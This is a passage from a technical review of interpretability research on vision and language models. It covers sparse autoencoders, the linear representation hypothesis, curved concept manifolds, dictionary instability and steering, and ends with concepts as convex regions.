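The vector b_dec is an offset that the method subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The encoder matrix W_enc has n rows, each a direction for detecting one concept, and the vector b_enc sets a threshold for each concept. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an atom is either inactive or present with a positive weight. The vector f holds these n weights. The n columns of the decoder matrix W_dec are the atoms, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Because the encoder and decoder directions are separate, an SAE can detect a concept along one vector and rebuild it along another, as the example of stripes and brightness requires.

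The first term of the objective penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the weights in f, and λ sets the balance between them. For a single atom of length 1 and an activation that extends a distance a along it, the best weight minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if this is negative. With λ = 0.4, a contribution of 1 shrinks to 0.8, and any contribution below 0.2 disappears. The penalty therefore removes small contributions but also causes large ones to be underestimated. Implementations usually fix the length of the atoms, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the atoms to match.

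Sparsity makes the atoms meaningful. Without it or some other constraint, one could replace U by UM and D by M⁻¹D, for any invertible matrix M, and reconstruct the data equally well from mixtures of the original atoms. Sparsity rules out most such mixtures because they make more atoms active.

A larger dictionary may still split one atom for dogs into separate atoms for breeds, and the training objective doesn't determine which is right. To reduce this splitting, Stevens and colleagues also train a "Matryoshka" version, named after the nested Russian dolls. Each training step samples ten lengths and, for each length m, the model has to reconstruct the activation from the first m atoms alone. This pushes the early atoms to cover general concepts, while later atoms can add detail.

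SAEs also partly resolve the polysemantic neurons that the older approach could not explain. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to InceptionV1's early layers and split some of these neurons into features with a more uniform meaning.

### What the linear hypothesis assumes

Everything an SAE rebuilds has the form x = Σ aᵢdᵢ, apart from the offset, where dᵢ is a fixed arrow and aᵢ is zero or positive. This is a special case of the sum of concept manifolds, in which every manifold is a straight ray. The claim that real activations have this form is the linear representation hypothesis, and it combines four premises:

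- Each concept has one direction.
- The length of its contribution is the concept's strength.
- The contributions of different concepts add.
- Only a few concepts are active at once.

If each concept has a single direction, monitoring it takes one dot product, and editing it means adding or removing one vector. It would be evidence against this premise if patches showed a concept to the same degree but the concept's contributions to their activations pointed in systematically different directions, as they would if hue formed a circle. A defender can always reply that red, green and blue are separate concepts, each with its own direction. The premise is therefore hard to refute unless people agree beforehand on what counts as one concept. A similar problem arises for single neurons.

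If the length of a concept's contribution measures the concept's strength, one can compare image patches by degree, and twice the length should mean twice as much fur. This premise would fail if doubling the contribution turned short fur into long fur, or if its length followed the picture's contrast more closely than the amount of fur. An SAE's output would not reveal either failure, because it is a positive number whether or not the premise holds.

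Additivity lets researchers study concepts separately, since a direction found on rabbits should also work on coats. They could test it with pairs of pictures that differ only in whether a horse, a sofa or a shirt has stripes. Subtracting the activation for the plain picture from the activation for the striped one should give about the same vector for each object. If the vector depended strongly on the object, a dictionary would need a separate atom for every combination, such as striped horses or striped sofas, and would lose most of its value as a compact description.

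If only a few concepts are active at once, a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions have a typical dot product of about 0.036. If 20 other concepts are active with strength 1, they typically shift the reading of a given concept by about 0.16, which is small enough to tell whether the concept is present. With 400 active concepts, the interference rises to about 0.72, and single readings become unreliable. Activations that took hundreds of atoms to rebuild would be evidence against sparsity, as would concepts that are always active. Position in the frame is probably one such concept, since every patch has a position.

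### Visual parts recovered without labels

Stevens and colleagues tested the method on DINOv3. They trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms, without labels, on 100 million ImageNet patch tokens from the "large" network, whose tokens have 1,024 entries. They then used ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined objects from 150 classes. For each class, they chose the one atom that best predicted it on the training images, and measured the result on the validation images.

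The main measure was average precision, which is higher the closer the patches of a class are to the top when all patches are ranked by one atom's weight. It is 1 if the patches of the class all come first. A class counts as covered if its best atom scores at least 0.3. Purity is the share of an atom's 16 strongest patches that belong to the class.

| Method | Atoms active per patch | Variance left unexplained | Mean average precision | Purity | Classes covered |
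|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 62% | 0.031 | 0.795 | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 256 | 35% | 0.093 | 0.612 | 7.9% |
| Standard SAE | 64.1 | 46% | 0.313 | 0.748 | 41.7% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 6.5 | 70% | 0.319 | 0.808 | 45.0% |

Both SAEs did far better than the older methods at isolating classes such as "person" and "toilet". The comparison with k-means probably makes the gap look larger than it is. The high purity and low coverage of the k-means clusters suggest that, with 16,384 of them, each covers only a small part of a class.

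The Matryoshka SAE has the best atoms in the table but leaves 70% of the variance in the activations unexplained. It reconstructs them less accurately than k-means, which replaces each activation with a single cluster centre. Stevens and colleagues conclude that accuracy and sparsity measure compression and are poor guides to whether an atom matches a concept. This is a fair conclusion, but the sum of directions that best matched human categories still leaves out most of what DINOv3 represents. More than half the classes also had no atom that reached the modest threshold of 0.3.

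The results on fish were stronger. Stevens and colleagues trained another Matryoshka SAE on 56,300 photographs from the FishVista collection and tested it on 4,600 others, labelled with ten expert-defined body parts such as the head, eye and dorsal fin. The best atoms reached a mean average precision of 0.610 and a purity of 0.931, and covered nine of the ten parts. Parts that filled more patches had better atoms, and rare parts were much harder to find. This matters for the intended scientific use, because an undescribed trait is quite likely to be rare.

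Larger networks gave better atoms, although their activations were harder to reconstruct. Coverage on ADE20K rose from 24.5% for the small DINOv3 model to 43.0% for the base model and 45.0% for the large one. All three were trained to imitate the same larger network, so Stevens and colleagues conjecture that they contain the same concepts. They also note that the SAEs for larger networks used more computing power in training, which could confound the comparison.

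These experiments show that single directions in DINOv3 track things people recognise, and labels were needed only to match atoms to names. They are weaker evidence that the network represents those things as directions. If "dorsal fin" were a region, an atom pointing at its middle would still be active on most fins and score well. A control with a randomly initialised network would also help, because SAEs trained on randomly initialised language models can score surprisingly well on common measures of interpretability.

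### Are the neurons already clean?

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, disputes that view of neurons in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). His informal "working hypothesis" is that most neurons have one main function and that the classic evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 was misread.

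He begins with the cat-and-car neuron. After looking again at the pictures that activate it, he concluded that it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes lower its value, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These results are encouraging because the proposed concept accounts for pictures beyond the cats and cars that prompted it.

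The evidence would be stronger with controlled pictures, because a network trained on photographs may combine the contour with fur or headlights. Only plain V shapes on an empty background, drawn at many angles and widths, would separate these influences. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

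Cammarata also re-examined the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. A car detector appeared to spread its output over several dog neurons, apparently storing the car as a combination that later neurons could decode. He now says no later neuron decodes that combination. It was the only such circuit he and Chris Olah had shown, and he knows of no other published example.

Cammarata's most relevant experiment for image networks concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neurons had been easy to interpret. He changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, kept the model size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many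 kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. Under superposition, one would expect neurons in smaller networks to combine unrelated concepts, but they did not.

If others can reproduce this, it will show that an image classifier can do without arbitrary mixtures. Existing networks such as DINOv3 may still have them, since their architectures and training differ. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers stayed messy, but he found that the neurons hardest to interpret had also come to respond to neighbouring concepts during training. He calls this recursive generalisation and gives the example of a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

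In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He compares this with a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, which found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its least strict measure.

That project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, so the comparison with Qwen3-32B mixes a change of model with a change of method. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same objection in the newsletter thezvi. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, on GPT-2 XL itself, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. There is more uncertainty about what counts as one meaning, and Cammarata says his percentages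 depend on where he sets that threshold and how many weak activations he includes.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The difficulty he raises is real, because an ingenious person can find a common description for almost any set of pictures. A description has to predict new cases before it is good evidence that a neuron has a single meaning.

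Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that even if researchers can understand part of what a neuron does, they will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might take part in something different when it fires together with another neuron. This problem would remain even if every neuron had a clear label, because a network's behaviour depends on combinations of neurons.

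In a companion paper of 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) partly answer the complaint about loose descriptions by testing whether descriptions predict a neuron's activations. They studied another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the studied model's prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that the strong activations, also the easiest to describe, account for most of the neurons' effect on its predictions. Telling passages from random text is a fairly easy test. In a harder one, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons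 are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, separated what activates a neuron from what the neuron contributes. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it contributes the name "John", since the tool is John the Ripper. A neuron can thus look polysemantic from its inputs and still have a simple effect. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This percentage is for language models and would need to be measured separately in image networks.

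As Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron in a transformer adds one fixed vector to the activation, multiplied by the neuron's value. A neuron therefore contributes along a single line, much as an SAE's atom does. Geometrically, then, the dispute between Cammarata and the users of SAEs is narrow. They disagree about whether the network supplies usable directions itself or a second model has to learn them. Either way, one direction may not be enough for a concept, since a hundred perfectly clean neurons, each for cars seen from a slightly different angle, could together cover a single curve.

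## What happens when a curved concept is described by directions

Representing a circle takes more than one direction. The number needed depends on how many can be active at once, as a small example shows.

### A circle worked by hand

Suppose a concept such as hue occupies a circle of radius 1, with every point equally likely. A featurizer has N atoms of length 1, spaced evenly around the circle, and may use one of them per point, with a non-negative weight. For a point at an angle φ from the nearest atom, the best weight is cos φ. This leaves an error of length sin φ, so the unexplained share of the squared length is sin² φ. Since φ is at most π/N, the average over the circle is

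1/2 − sin(2π/N) / (4π/N).

The average error is about 5% with 8 atoms. It falls below 1% at 19 atoms (0.91%, compared with 1.01% at 18) and below 0.01% at 182. For large N, the formula is close to 3.3/N².

If two atoms can be active at once, four atoms at right angles represent the circle exactly. The point at 30 degrees, for example, is 0.87 times the atom at 0 degrees plus 0.5 times the atom at 90 degrees. Directions can therefore reconstruct a curved concept, and the objection is to how they organise it. Someone who inspects the atoms one at a time sees either 19 narrow ranges of hue or four broad, overlapping ones, and can see the circle only by considering all the atoms together.

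Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a more general result. If a concept spans s dimensions and has length t, and only k atoms can be active at once, with k smaller than s, then keeping the error below ε at every point requires a number of atoms that grows at least as fast as (t/ε) to the power (s − k)/k. For the circle with one active atom, the exponent is 1, so halving the permitted error doubles the number of atoms. For a concept that spans six dimensions, again with one active atom, the exponent is 5, so halving the error multiplies the number by 32. If six atoms can be active at once and weights can be negative, six atoms are enough. The theorem applies only to concepts that fill at least a small patch of the directions in their subspace. A thin curve that winds through six dimensions doesn't, and may need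 far fewer atoms.

### Why training might favour many atoms

A sparse autoencoder that may use two atoms per circle could settle on the four-atom solution, but the usual penalty on the sum of the weights favors adding more. With four atoms, the point at 45 degrees needs two weights of 0.71, or 1.41 in total, whereas an atom pointing straight at it would need a weight of only 1. The total weight needed for exact reconstruction, averaged over the circle, falls from 1.27 with four atoms to 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with sixteen. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that, for concepts that fill a whole sphere, a suitable extra direction lowers the training loss even when the existing atoms already span the subspace. Their proof assumes a moderate penalty and the best possible weights for every point.

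Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed this in training. As they added atoms, their SAEs covered a circle with shorter and shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of atoms. On some higher-dimensional spheres, it was still falling at 10,000 atoms. They worried that an SAE might use its atoms on a common curved concept and never learn the rare ones. In a simulation with one curved concept among many simple on-or-off concepts, an SAE with 100 million atoms learned only 3 million concepts.

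Michaud and colleagues also found the best evidence against this worry. When they let the length of the points vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a concept could be present more or less strongly, the gains stopped at about two atoms per dimension, which for a circle is the four-atom solution.

The encoder probably explains the difference. If the encoder's threshold is 0.9, an atom is active within 26 degrees of its direction on a circle of radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and nowhere at radius 0.5. No single threshold can make the atom active on the same short arc at every radius. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof avoids this obstacle because it uses the optimal weights for each point instead of computing them with an encoder.

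If many atoms cover one curve, neighbouring atoms should be almost parallel, but the evidence from real dictionaries is mixed. Michaud and colleagues found a meaningful fraction of such pairs in an SAE with 7,680 atoms that they trained on an early layer of InceptionV1, but few in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for a Google language model. Even the InceptionV1 pairs may just be duplicates, which the penalty hardly discourages.

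### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) define these possibilities formally in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. An SAE captures a manifold at precision ε if one fixed group of atoms, with the weights the SAE actually assigns, reconstructs every point on the manifold to within ε. The group can have no more atoms than the number of dimensions the manifold spans.

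The alternative is tiling, in which many atoms each respond to a limited stretch of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms. In shattering, the stretches hardly overlap, so different points use different atoms, as in the 19-atom circle. In dilution, several atoms are active at each point and the active set changes gradually along the manifold, as it would if five of the 19 atoms were active at a time. There are then many more atoms than dimensions in the span, and no small group of atoms accounts for the whole manifold.

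They also proved a recovery theorem, which gives sufficient conditions for capture. Suppose a manifold spans s dimensions, the dictionary contains s atoms that span the same subspace, and the SAE reconstructs points on the manifold with a small error. Suppose also that no two atoms in the dictionary are too nearly parallel, meaning that the dot product of any two is smaller in absolute value than 1/(2s − 1). Then an idealised decoder that uses this dictionary captures the manifold with an error proportional to the reconstruction error. For a circle, the limit on the dot product is 1/3, so every pair of atoms must be at least 70 degrees apart. For a sphere in three dimensions, the limit is 1/5, which requires about 78 degrees.

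The theorem has limited application to ordinary SAEs because it assumes that the right atoms already exist, and doesn't show that training will find them. The idealised decoder can also use negative weights, which a standard SAE cannot. With non-negative weights, two atoms cover less than half of a circle centred on the origin. The four-atom solution covers the whole circle but violates the incoherence condition, because opposite atoms have a dot product of −1. Near-parallel pairs like those in the InceptionV1 dictionary also violate this condition.

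Bhalla and colleagues therefore also tested SAEs on synthetic data built from known shapes. They used eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips and helices, with six variants of each. They placed these 48 shapes at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space, and made each data point by adding one point from each of four shapes. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest weights for each activation and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty on the weights. To score a shape, they chose the few atoms that best matched its known contribution and measured how much of that contribution those atoms rebuilt.

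Scores were best with k near 4 and fell when k was lower or higher. Unrelated shapes shared atoms at the lowest values of k, while at high values many redundant atoms were active at each point and the shapes were diluted. In a similar test, Fel and colleagues report that a TopK SAE recovered about 53% of the variance of each shape, compared with 93–97% for block-sparse featurizers.

The best setting was a compromise, since its four active atoms allowed only one per shape. The shapes span between two and three dimensions on average, so full bases for four of them would take about ten atoms. The benchmark is also easier than a real network in one respect, because the spans of its 48 shapes total 126 dimensions and could all fit into 128 without overlapping, which concepts in superposition cannot do.

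### Tuning curves in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues ran their trained-network experiments on a language model, not an image model. They collected activations from Llama-3.1-8B for sentences in which one quantity varied, such as "They are {age} years old". Days of the week formed a circle, years a helix, temperatures a line, and colours a curved surface with coordinates for hue and lightness. The team trained five SAE designs on 500 million tokens of text and analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

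None of this led to compact capture. The share of each manifold that a group of atoms could rebuild kept rising well after the group had more atoms than the manifold's span had dimensions, a sign of dilution. Plotted along a manifold, the atoms' weights formed smooth, overlapping peaks like the tuning curves of neurons. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports that on the temperature manifold, an atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was active at one end and an atom for extreme heat at the other. Dalili and Mahdavi found similar fragmentation in another language model, Mistral-7B, where 12 atoms were the main contributors to the ring of months.

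The years are a less clear example. Most of the SAEs learned some atoms for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade. This could be a fragmented helix, but it could equally be two separate concepts, since people write years as digits. Ten atoms for the digit and ten for the decade are also enough to distinguish a hundred years, which would take a hundred atoms if each year had its own.

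No one has yet shown how far these results carry over to image networks. InceptionV1's curve detectors each respond most strongly to a limited range of orientations, which looks like tiling. But the Llama manifolds come from sentence templates that vary one quantity at a time, which photographs rarely do.

### Each design assumes a geometry

The results so far depend partly on the type of autoencoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unavoidable, because every encoder restricts the set of activations on which an atom can be active. The paper calls this set the atom's receptive field. An atom can represent a single concept only if its receptive field fits the region the concept occupies.

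In a ReLU encoder, the receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of JumpReLU, which also removes weights below a learned threshold. Both suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from all others. A TopK encoder compares atoms with one another, so its receptive fields are cones around certain directions. It suits concepts that differ in angle, and because k is fixed, it assumes all concepts need the same number of atoms.

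Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters far from the origin, where a flat boundary could isolate them, and others closer in, where it could not. They scored atoms by F1, which is 1 if an atom is active on all points of a concept and on no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms scored 1 on separable clusters but never exceeded 0.5 on inseparable ones.

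Another test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's intrinsic dimension, while the other designs used more atoms for the higher-dimensional clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues then built an autoencoder called SpaDE to handle both difficulties. It compares an activation with a set of learned points, called prototypes, and gives a few nearby ones positive weights that sum to 1. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. The researchers also trained all four designs, with 200 atoms each, on DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE had the most class-specific atoms, with a perfect score for a few classes, including the tench and the French horn.

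This supports the claim that designs are not interchangeable, both in toy data and in an image network. It is weaker evidence that SpaDE is the better design because, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, the tests used mutually exclusive concepts rather than sums of concepts.

Bhalla and colleagues proved that prototypes cannot separate such sums, because each prototype stands for one particular combination. If hue needs ten prototypes and position needs ten, their combinations need a hundred, whereas twenty directional atoms could represent both by addition. On Llama activations, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance. Prototypes therefore suit separate clusters, while directions suit sums, but neither provides a single unit for a curved concept that is part of a sum.

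The claim that an SAE can find only concepts of a matching shape also needs qualifying, because Hindupur and colleagues' F1 scores measure each atom separately. By that measure, an SAE that encodes a circle with four atoms fails to find it, even though the four atoms together represent it exactly.

### Unstable dictionaries and weak steering

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points often learn different atoms. Bhalla and colleagues explain this by tiling. If eight atoms cover a circle evenly, turning them all by 20 degrees gives another dictionary that fits the data equally well. In support, they compared SAEs of different designs and found that the decoder directions agreed only weakly, while the arrangement of points on a given manifold agreed strongly.

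That agreement is partly a consequence of accurate reconstruction, since any SAE that rebuilds the activations well has to preserve the layout of the points. Dictionaries can also be unstable without any curved concepts:

- *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, reports experiments on synthetic data made only of straight directions. Recovery was best when the number of active atoms matched the true number, which was 8, and worse otherwise. The size of the dictionary mattered too.
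- *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces instability to directions that resemble each other. When its synthetic concepts shared a common component, standard SAEs lost over 95% of their atoms, which were never active.
- *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats the problem as a property of the method. It calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same atoms, apart from their order and sign.

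Curvature is therefore enough to cause instability, but instability can have other causes. Unlike the other explanations, the tiling explanation predicts that independent runs will disagree mainly about atoms on curved concepts and agree about concepts that are single directions. Testing this requires runs with different starting points. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that one design, the archetypal SAE, seemed stable only because both runs began from the same cluster centres.

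Bhalla and colleagues give a similar explanation for why changing a single atom often has weak or erratic effects on a network's output. Suppose we try to move an activation from 0 to 90 degrees on the circle by adding the atom that points to 90 degrees. Adding it with weight 1 gives a point at 45 degrees with length 1.41, and weight 3 gives a point at 72 degrees with length 3.16. As the weight grows, the activation gets closer to 90 degrees without reaching it, and moves further from anything the network normally produces.

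Weak steering is unavoidable if the concept is a circle, but it also has other causes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes atoms by whether their labels describe the inputs that activate them or their effect on the output. In the Gemma 2 language models, atoms steered well when they had a strong effect on the output that matched their labels, but not when their labels matched only the input. On this account, many steering failures come from choosing the wrong atoms.

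The arrangement of the atoms seems to matter too. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used how crowded an atom's neighbourhood in the dictionary is to partly predict how strongly one must change the atom to get a fixed effect. The rank correlation was at most 0.546 in magnitude, and in one of the models crowding predicted only whether an atom could steer at all. Atoms may be crowded because they tile a curve or because they are near copies of each other, so this result doesn't decide between the explanations.

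### Putting the atoms back together

If the atoms of an SAE contain a curved concept between them, one could keep the SAE and look for the groups afterwards. Similar directions are a poor guide to these groups. Atoms that capture a manifold may be perpendicular, and atoms on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the pattern of which atoms are active together, and modelled it with the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. They set σᵢ to 1 if atom i is active and to −1 if it isn't, and fitted the probability of each pattern as

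p(σ) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ + Σ hᵢσᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly atoms i and j depend on each other, given the activity of all the other atoms. If the atoms for sand and parasols are active together only because both tend to appear with the sea, the coupling between them should be close to zero.

A clustering algorithm then groups atoms with strong couplings of either sign, because atoms that are rarely active together may still belong to the same manifold. In a captured manifold, the same atoms are active everywhere, so the couplings should be mostly positive. In a shattered one, they should be mostly negative, because when one atom is active the others are not. In a diluted one, they should be mixed. Finally, the method checks whether the weights within each group vary along only a few dimensions.

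On the synthetic data, the groups matched the true shapes and reproduced their geometry, most clearly with 8 to 16 active atoms. On Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of association, using the three best atoms for each of colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three manifolds cleanly, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is. Similarity of directions and ordinary correlation failed to separate them. The test was small and used only nine atoms, which the researchers had chosen with the help of labels.

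Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a manifold nobody had looked for, which represents the degree of measurement error in scientific text. These examples are promising, but the couplings can mislead, because two concepts that often occur together, such as grass and sky, may remain coupled if no other atom explains the connection. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after the fact "a workaround, not a solution", and note that clustering works worst under dilution, the condition they found in real SAEs.

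Other researchers have had some success with grouping atoms. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) grouped the atoms of a driving model's SAE by simple correlation and obtained four clusters of 27 to 64 atoms each. The clusters separated left turns, right turns, and slow and fast driving straight ahead, although the method used neither route nor speed. However, they divide speed into two ranges and don't recover it as a continuous coordinate. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) applied a similar procedure at a larger scale and obtained 814 clusters. Grouping may also help with steering, since *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) suggests including the related atoms that a concept has split into.

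Grouping atoms may well be enough for someone who wants to read or monitor a concept. Bhalla and colleagues found that projecting activations onto the subspace defined by a group's atoms showed the days and colours more faithfully than the SAE's own weights did. But if an SAE fails to learn rare concepts because it used its atoms on common ones, grouping cannot recover them. The main alternative is to build the groups into the featurizer from the start, as block-sparse featurizers do. However, Jerpelea and Ananthram, cited in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), found that a single synthetic concept could still split across two blocks, each holding a complementary part.

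## Concepts as bounded regions

In a sparse autoencoder, each atom is a direction, and an activation can extend any distance along it. A longer contribution from a "rabbit" atom means that the concept is more strongly present, but it isn't clear what that could mean once a picture already shows a perfectly typical rabbit. On a rival account, a concept is a bounded region. An activation expresses the concept if the relevant part of the activation falls inside the region, and expresses it well if that part lies close to typical examples.

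### Conceptual spaces

This account began as a theory of human thought. In *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, the philosopher Gärdenfors sorts information into domains such as colour, shape, space and force, each with its own geometry. A concept such as "red" is a region within a domain. His best-known hypothesis is that natural concepts occupy convex regions. Natural concepts are roughly those that many languages have a word for and that people learn without much teaching. In *Spaces in the Brain*, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016) call this hypothesis a strong assumption but say it holds for many perceptual categories, including colours, tastes and vowels.

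The main argument for convexity is that it makes concepts easy to learn. If red is a convex region, someone who knows that two shades are red can infer that every shade between them is red, and from three red shades they can infer that every shade in the triangle between them is red. Gärdenfors also argues that convex concepts help people agree on what a word means.

Convexity also follows if people classify things by comparing them with typical examples, or prototypes. Suppose a thing x belongs with prototype p if it is at least as close to p as to any other prototype q. The condition ‖x − p‖² ≤ ‖x − q‖² simplifies to

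2x · (q − p) ≤ ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²,

which describes everything on one side of a flat boundary. The region for p is what all these half-spaces have in common, and an overlap of convex sets is convex. For the same reason, "red and round" is convex if "red" and "round" are. "Red or green" need not be, because a path from red to green can pass through yellow.

Treating concepts as bounded regions presupposes a fixed way of measuring distance. *What Homophones Say about Words* raises the worry that no single measure works across contexts. For example, a Ferrari is closer to a Volkswagen Beetle than to a diamond, unless one is thinking about price. The paper suggests that some dimensions, such as whether a thing is alive, may be privileged. In a neural network, each layer supplies coordinates, but a nonlinear step to the next layer can make a convex region non-convex, so a concept can be called convex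 only relative to a particular layer.

Convexity is also consistent with the view that concepts are directions, since a ray is convex and so is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Gärdenfors's account differs from that view in the limits it places on the region and the role it gives to typical members.

### Dropping the flat boundary

TCAV needs a flat boundary that separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, relax this requirement. They also start from labelled examples, but they train a classifier with a curved boundary. In its usual form, the classifier computes

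s(x) = Σ cᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b,

where the xᵢ are activations for example pictures, and cᵢ is positive for pictures with the concept and negative for the others. The concept activation region is the set where s(x) is positive. Far from every example the exponentials vanish, so the region is bounded whenever b is negative. In place of TCAV's derivative, the method can count how many pictures of a class fall inside the region.

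If activations with the concept cluster around the origin and the others form a ring around them, no flat boundary can separate the two groups, but s(x) separates them easily. Because the formula uses only distances between activations, rotating the whole space doesn't change the result. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that their regions follow the distribution of concepts better than single vectors do, and that the resulting explanations agree better with human annotations.

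The regions need not be convex or connected. This makes the method useful when examples of a concept fall into several clusters, but a good fit is therefore no evidence for Gärdenfors's hypothesis. With a large γ, the classifier can fit a small separate region around each example, so it has to be tested on pictures outside its training set to tell whether the region reflects how the network represents the concept or only which examples were chosen.

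### How convex are the classes of a trained network?

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues directly measured the convexity of decision regions. A decision region contains all the activations that a model assigns to one class. They used self-supervised models of images, sound, human movement, text and blood cells. For a model without class labels, they first trained a linear classifier on its last layer.

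One study computed two convexity scores at each layer. For Euclidean convexity, it placed ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between two activations from the same class and ran the rest of the network from each point. The score is the share of these points that the network still assigns to the class. For graph convexity, it linked every activation to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path through these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of intermediate activations on the path that belong to the class. A crescent-shaped class can have low Euclidean convexity but high graph convexity.

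Both kinds of convexity were widespread in every type of model. Randomly assigned labels would give a graph score of about one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1% for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. All measured scores were significantly above this baseline. Fine-tuning a model on the class labels generally made the classes more convex.

In the last layer, the region assigned to each class is always convex in the Euclidean sense. The classifier picks the class with the highest linear score, and the difference between two linear scores changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so a class that has the highest score at two points also has it everywhere between them. Earlier layers have no such guarantee. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that in ReLU networks, the inputs of one class form a union of flat-sided pieces, and that this union can be disconnected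 with only two layers. Convexity scores are therefore informative only in the early and middle layers.

Tětková and colleagues found that classes with more convex regions before fine-tuning had higher recall afterwards. The correlations in their preprint are weak, at 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, so either score accounts for about 5% of the variation in recall. Convexity may not cause the higher recall, because classes whose members look much alike could be both more convex and easier to learn. Jensen (2025), in the university news article *Peeking inside AI brains*, turns the correlation into a rule that the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn a specialist task. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, found that convexity in vision transformers also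 correlates with agreement with human behaviour.

These studies support interpolation between members of a class. They provide little evidence that concepts have bounded regions, since a decision region can extend indefinitely. They also concern whole activations, but a token that shows brown fur on the left of a lawn would have to belong to several regions at once.

### A dictionary of 32,000 concepts

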